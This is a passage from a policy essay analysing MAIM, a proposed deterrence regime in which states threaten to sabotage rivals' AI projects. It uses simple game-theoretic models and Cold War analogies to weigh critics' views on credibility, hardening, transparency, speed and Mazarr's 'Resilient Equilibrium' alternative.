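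MIRI makes the same criticism. Sabotage is supposed to deter by denial, which means persuading a rival that its project will fail. Since sabotage will probably only delay the project, governments may have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to end in war. The author describes war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. The author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, but notes that the sample is small.

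Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without stopping AI. A rival might choose less alarming methods or have to spend research money on protection. This reply has some merit, because B has options besides making a bid or giving up AI. If a slower project, developed in step with A's, is worth 60 to B, B will prefer it to the bid whenever s is above 0.3. But B also has to believe that A will leave the slower project alone.

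In an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage causing at least six months' delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI down. That figure includes cases in which China has already attacked, so it cannot be read as the chance that MAIM keeps the peace.

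### Adding the value of delay

In the earlier model of reciprocal fear, A does better to strike if it thinks the chance of B attacking is above a / (a + b − c), where A loses a if only A strikes, b if only B does, and c if both do. If the target is a data centre that directs no weapons, b equals c and the threshold is 1, so fear alone never gives A a reason to bomb it. The model leaves out A's actual motive, delaying B's AI.

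Let D be the value of that delay to A, in the same units as its losses. A gains D by striking whether or not B was about to attack, since the chips burn in either case. If q is the chance that B will attack, striking is now better than waiting when

q × b > q × c + (1 − q) × a − D,

which rearranges to

q > (a − D) / (a + b − c).

Suppose that any war between A and B would cost A 100, whoever started it, so that a, b and c are all 100.

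| Value of the delay (D) | Chance of attack above which A strikes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0 |

If D is above 100, A strikes even if it is certain that B would never attack.

The threshold of 0.4 is the same as in the earlier example of vulnerable missiles, but A has a different reason to strike. With the missiles, striking first reduced the damage A suffered in a war from 100 to 70. Here the damage is 100 however the war begins, but striking also brings a delay worth 60, for a net loss of 40. Waiting has the same expected loss when the chance of attack is 40 per cent. A strikes because it will probably have to fight anyway and would rather fight with B's AI set back.

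A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, could therefore set off a denial strike that looked foolish the month before. The two kinds of instability also need different remedies. Putting missiles in submarines narrows the gap between b and c, but in this example b and c are already equal. B can discourage A only by raising a, reducing D, or giving A less reason to expect an attack.

A value of 60 for D is very high. D is the chance that the strike works, times the length of the delay in years, times the value of a year's delay. If a strike has a 0.75 chance of causing eight months' delay, which is in the range of the earlier estimates, D is half the value of a year's delay. For D to reach 60, A's leaders would have to value a year's delay at 120, which is more than they would give to avoid the war. To strike without any fear of attack, they would have to value it at more than 200. They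 might do so if they believed that B was about to dominate them forever and that the extra months would let them escape. The months would be worth much less if they only postponed B's domination.

The required value of the delay falls quickly if A expects a milder reply. If A thinks B would answer secret sabotage with something that does A only 10 units of harm, the sabotage is worthwhile as long as the delay is worth more than 10. So the threats on the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder are much more believable than those on the upper ones.

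#### How MAD gets in the way of MAIM

B's nuclear weapons protect its data centres even though the data centres contribute nothing to the weapons. With the earlier figures for vulnerable forces (a = 20, b = 100, c = 70), a delay worth 60 would make A strike even if it had no fear of attack. With the figures for secure forces (90, 100 and 95), the same delay would make A strike only if it put the probability of attack above 30 / 95, or about 0.32.

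Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is that a nuclear power can deter a state that threatens to sabotage it. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The better MAD works, the safer it is to make a bid for dominance, at least until the AI is powerful enough to overcome MAD.

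### Mutual vulnerability

Stability during the Cold War depended on both sides' cities being vulnerable and their weapons being protected, though people often attribute it to mutual vulnerability in general. Anyone who recommends leaving data centres exposed therefore has to say whether data centres are more like cities or weapons.

Data centres resemble cities in some ways: they are large, valuable and impossible to hide, and their owner doesn't need them to retaliate. If one state bombs a rival's training site, the rival is not pushed to fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore propose leaving data centres exposed without recreating the danger that Wohlstetter saw in parked bombers.

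But A gains nothing from destroying a city. It threatens B's cities to influence B, and the threat has failed if A has to carry it out. A does gain D from destroying the data centre, even if B has done everything A asked, which makes an AI project a poor hostage. B may reasonably fear that if it slows down and stays vulnerable, A will bomb its data centres anyway at a convenient moment, perhaps when A is about to make its own bid.

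Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He says the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make such strikes an accepted practice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they drew the parallel with MAD only as a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They therefore find it unhelpful to ask whether MAIM meets the conditions for MAD.

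This answer disposes of some criticisms better than others. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of MAD, most of which they think MAIM lacks:

- a clear line that a rival must not cross
- a clear view of an attack on its way
- certainty about who launched it
- retaliatory forces that very probably survive
- retaliation that very probably succeeds
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of all this.

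Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state does not need forces that survive a first strike in order to sabotage a rival that hasn't attacked it. They also say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who committed the sabotage, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever the saboteur might be. But they argue in the same essay that if other communication fails, early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. B may not recognize anonymous sabotage as a signal. Its engineers might blame a spoiled training run on a software bug, as Iran's at first blamed Stuxnet's damage on bad parts. To warn B, A has to let B know that it was attacked, and probably by whom, which invites retaliation.

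MAIM also still needs a visible line. A nuclear explosion is a single unmistakable event, but a state can approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a very destructive cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a government can avoid the American threat by leaving the power grid alone, but to avoid a strike under MAIM it must decide how much of its ordinary AI research to give up.

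The vulnerability may also be less mutual than the name implies, because China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. If China's only realistic choices were cyberattacks and nuclear missiles, the United States might think it could safely ignore the threat of anything in between.

### Hardening and dispersal

Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting data centres to building missile defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Strategists feared that a state might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state put its AI project in a bunker, its rivals would lose the ability to stop a bid for dominance, and might panic.

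Frelinger and Mueller draw on a different part of Cold War experience in their proposal, "AGI Rideout". In nuclear jargon, riding out an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating, which required hidden submarines and hardened silos. Their strategy would make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would not be worthwhile, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Governments should reinforce data centres if doing so is like hardening silos, but should sign a treaty against it if it is like building missile defences.

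Each comparison gets something right.

| What B protects | A's temptation to attack | What B can do more safely |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, in silos and submarines | Falls | Wait before retaliating |
| Cities, with missile defences | May rise, if A fears a first strike by B | Strike first |
| Data centres | Falls | Complete a bid for dominance |

In the model, better protection reduces D. If it halves the chance that a strike on B's data centres succeeds, a D of 60 falls to 30, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Someone who mainly wants to prevent attacks should welcome this as much as a hardened silo, but it is a loss for someone who mainly wants to prevent bids for dominance, because B has less reason to hold back.

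Delaney recognises in his IAPS essay that the advice depends on which outcome one prefers. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American sprint should build data centres in remote places and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without missiles. Someone who prefers the sprint should harden data centres, learn to train models at scattered sites and promise severe retaliation.

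Weak cybersecurity seems a bad way to preserve vulnerability, though, because the gaps that let in Chinese saboteurs would also let in thieves. A stolen model could not be recalled, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The case for remote sites is stronger, because they make an attack less deadly without making it easier for a criminal to copy the weights.

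#### The danger while the bunkers go up

Announcing that a data centre will soon be hard to attack may provoke a strike, even though a data centre that is already hard to attack discourages one. Suppose A believes there is a 0.8 chance that B's project is a bid for dominance, and expects to know for certain in a year. A strike would benefit A by 30 if the project is a bid and by nothing otherwise, and B's retaliation would harm A by 20. Assume for simplicity that B will not attack first.

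Striking now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4. Waiting a year, and striking only if the project turns out to be a bid, is worth 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 8. A therefore waits, and there is a one-in-five chance that it never attacks. Suppose B then starts building a bunker that will make the project impossible to attack within the year. Waiting is now worth nothing, while striking now is still worth 4, so A strikes at once.

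Hendrycks and Khoja have a point, then, when they warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but their argument is mainly about timing. If B had protected its sites years earlier, when a strike would have gained A very little, A would not have faced a last chance to strike. Protection is also less alarming if everyone does it for ordinary reasons. After the drone attacks of 2026, a foreign government that sees a company spread its customers' data over more sites learns very little about the company's plans for superintelligence.

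Dispersing a project can alarm rivals more than thick walls do if it makes the project hard to find. If B has ten known sites, A gains less from one strike but can still see roughly what B is building. If some of the sites are secret, A also has to wonder how many more there are. Governments that want to discourage attacks without alarming rivals should therefore prefer open duplication to concealment, even if concealment is cheaper.

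#### What protection can't do

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a government pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and may get little for its money if it leaves weak points that an attacker can target. He adds that making success unlikely deters an attack only if trying it involves some expense or risk. A missile strike with a 5 per cent chance of success is almost certainly a bad bet. A cyberattack with the same chance may be worth trying every week if it costs little and nobody can trace it. Protection should therefore be better at deterring bombing than hacking.

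Mueller describes two other approaches, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance or rewards. In the model, the threat of retaliation raises a. Rewards do too, if B would withdraw them after an attack. Reassurance reduces D by making A less afraid of what B would do with its AI. A government can combine these approaches, but a severe threat can undermine the reassurance. If B promises massive retaliation for any interference with its AI, A may become more suspicious of what B plans to do with it.

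### Transparency

In nuclear strategy, telling a rival how many missiles you have may calm it, but telling it where your submarines are lets it sink them. The location of a large AI data centre is rarely much of a secret, so the main thing inspectors could reveal is how close the project is to success. That information can also be dangerous, because a denial strike depends so much on timing.

Suppose that stopping a real bid is worth 80 to A and that B's retaliation would do A 40 units of harm. Without inspections, A strikes only if it puts the chance of a bid above 0.5. If its estimate is 0.7, it strikes, so perfect inspections would reduce the chance of an attack from 1 to 0.7. But if its estimate is 0.3, A would not strike without inspections, and they would raise the chance of an attack from 0 to 0.3, the chance that inspectors find a bid.

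Supporters of MAIM reply that B would know about the inspections too. If B is sure that A will detect and attack any bid, and will not attack anything else, B has no reason to make one. This is the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model. It requires inspectors to tell a bid from ordinary research, and B to trust A's restraint.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, is sceptical that inspectors can do their job. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needs few chips. Arnold's example is R1, which DeepSeek trained with much less computing infrastructure than American laboratories used, and which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government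 that counts only chips and data centres could miss progress in algorithms or data efficiency.

Arnold adds that states afraid of sabotage have good reason to hide their progress and spread false information about it. Inspections could also help a rival steal the technology, so monitoring would be hard to distinguish from industrial espionage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the problem, since governments may consider sabotage even without a named strategy. But an explicit threat gives a state another reason to conceal its work, so MAIM can reduce the visibility it depends on.

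They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular. A has to know about B's project to threaten it accurately, but A would learn enough only from the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. A could instead threaten something else that B values, but that would be blackmail over targets unrelated to any dangerous AI. This is less of a problem if A's spies already know a fair amount. Rough knowledge might be enough for a mild threat, which might secure limited inspections and then better knowledge.

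#### What inspectors would need to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a state's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would help a rival worried about AI in missiles, but it would do less for MAIM because an intelligence recursion could begin on a company's ordinary commercial chips.

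MIRI would instead set the limit at an earlier stage, on things that outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors could then raise the alarm long before anyone had a decisive system, which would leave more time to negotiate and make a mistaken accusation easier to correct. However, states would also have to give up a great deal of harmless and profitable AI. Such an agreement would be more like a ban on making the material for bombs than like MAD.

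### Speed

When two sides have vulnerable missiles, having little time makes both more likely to fire. Arnold describes a similar "preemptive spiral" for AI, in which a state close to superintelligence expects an attack, thinks it will lose if the attack comes, and concludes that "we must attack them first". Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The spiral depends on what the state attacks. Suppose B is close to finishing its model and fears that A will bomb the training site. Bombing A's data centres would not help, because A's missiles and bombers would still be ready, and it might remove A's last doubts about attacking. To protect its project by force, B would have to destroy the missiles, bombers and hacking units that A could use against it. B would then be trying to disarm A, with the dangers of attacking a nuclear power's forces. B might try this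 against a weak opponent, but is very unlikely to try it against one with submarines at sea.

B can protect its project more safely by finishing sooner or hiding it. Suppose sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the project in any month, and the project needs 12 months.

| What B does | Time needed | Monthly risk | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on openly | 12 months | 5% | 54% |
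| Sprints | 8 months | 5% | 66% |
| Hides and disperses the work | 14 months | 1% | 87% |
| Bombs A's data centres | 12 months | 5% or more | 54% or less |

Fear of a denial strike therefore gives B reason to sprint and to hide its progress. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and a sprint would give them less time to test whether they could control the result. Hiding leaves A with worse information, which makes mistaken attacks more likely. A could strike early, but it would do so to stop B from finishing, and B would have gained nothing by striking A's data centres first.

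So only the side that fears being too late is under pressure to strike quickly. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also noticed that B can in effect veto A's threat of sabotage if it can reach superintelligence before A acts and then prevent the attack. The threat may therefore encourage B to try to reach superintelligence first.

#### How much time there would be

MAIM works only if the interval between the first clear sign of a bid and its success is longer than the time A needs to notice, decide and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI thinks it might be too fast for anyone to detect and respond to. If A needs three months to respond and the recursion takes a year, A has time to send a warning first. If the recursion takes six weeks, A has to act on an earlier, vaguer sign and will make more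 mistakes.

Mistakes on the lowest rungs need not be disastrous. If A wrongly spoils a training run, B's engineers can restore a saved copy of the weights and lose perhaps a few weeks. Covert sabotage can be reversed, much as the Air Force's fail-safe procedure let bombers take off on a doubtful warning and turn back. A missile strike on a data centre can't be undone in this way, so a short interval is most dangerous if it makes governments skip the lower rungs.

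In another chapter of that collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. A fast and transparent race would shorten that period and let governments form a shared idea of the risks. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 2 per cent a month, the total risk over an ambiguous period of 12 months would be about 22 per cent. If a faster race cut the period to four months but raised the monthly risk to 5 per cent, the total would fall to about 19 per cent. But if haste raised the monthly risk to 7 per cent, the total would be about 25 per cent, and the slower race would be safer.

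Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency. Governments that feared sabotage would want to race quickly and in secret, which would shorten the dangerous period but make each month of it worse.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium" that does without the threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would closely watch the other's progress, invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to hurt. Mazarr considers the last part the most important. It includes dispersing and hardening data centres, protecting power grids and other essential services, and preparing people to cope when those services fail.

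In the model, most of this reduces D. A state gains less by delaying its rival when it is only slightly behind, and less still if the rival's data centres are hard to destroy and the rival's AI could do it less harm. None of this requires either government to guess when the other has become too dangerous.

The promise not to attack is the weakest part of Mazarr's proposal. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states have a reason to wage preventive war if they believe AGI would let a rival dominate them, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. A state's promise not to attack would therefore be least believable when it most feared a rival's AGI, which is also when the promise would matter most. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough and treats them as a base for other measures.

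Mazarr also draws on the Cold War when he describes resilience as partly an attempt to create an equivalent of guaranteed retaliation. This comparison needs care because the United States and China already have nuclear forces that could retaliate after losing their data centres. Hardening data centres would usefully protect their AI projects but add almost nothing to those forces. If either government put off protecting its submarines and command systems because its AI industry had become resilient, it would be neglecting the forces it needs to retaliate.

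The larger disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about how superintelligence will arrive. If it comes as gradually as Mazarr expects, a state that has promised restraint can watch a rival pull ahead in one field and still have time to respond. But if an intelligence recursion can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, that restraint may leave the state unable to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja would use sabotage to prevent that, but they don't see it as a permanent solution either. They want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a safer, verifiable arrangement. Mazarr would start building trust without the threat of sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals will accept inspections only under pressure. A government could combine parts of both approaches by accepting inspections and protecting its known sites without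 saying whether it would ever sabotage a rival. Its rival would then have to judge whether the government was holding back or planning an attack.
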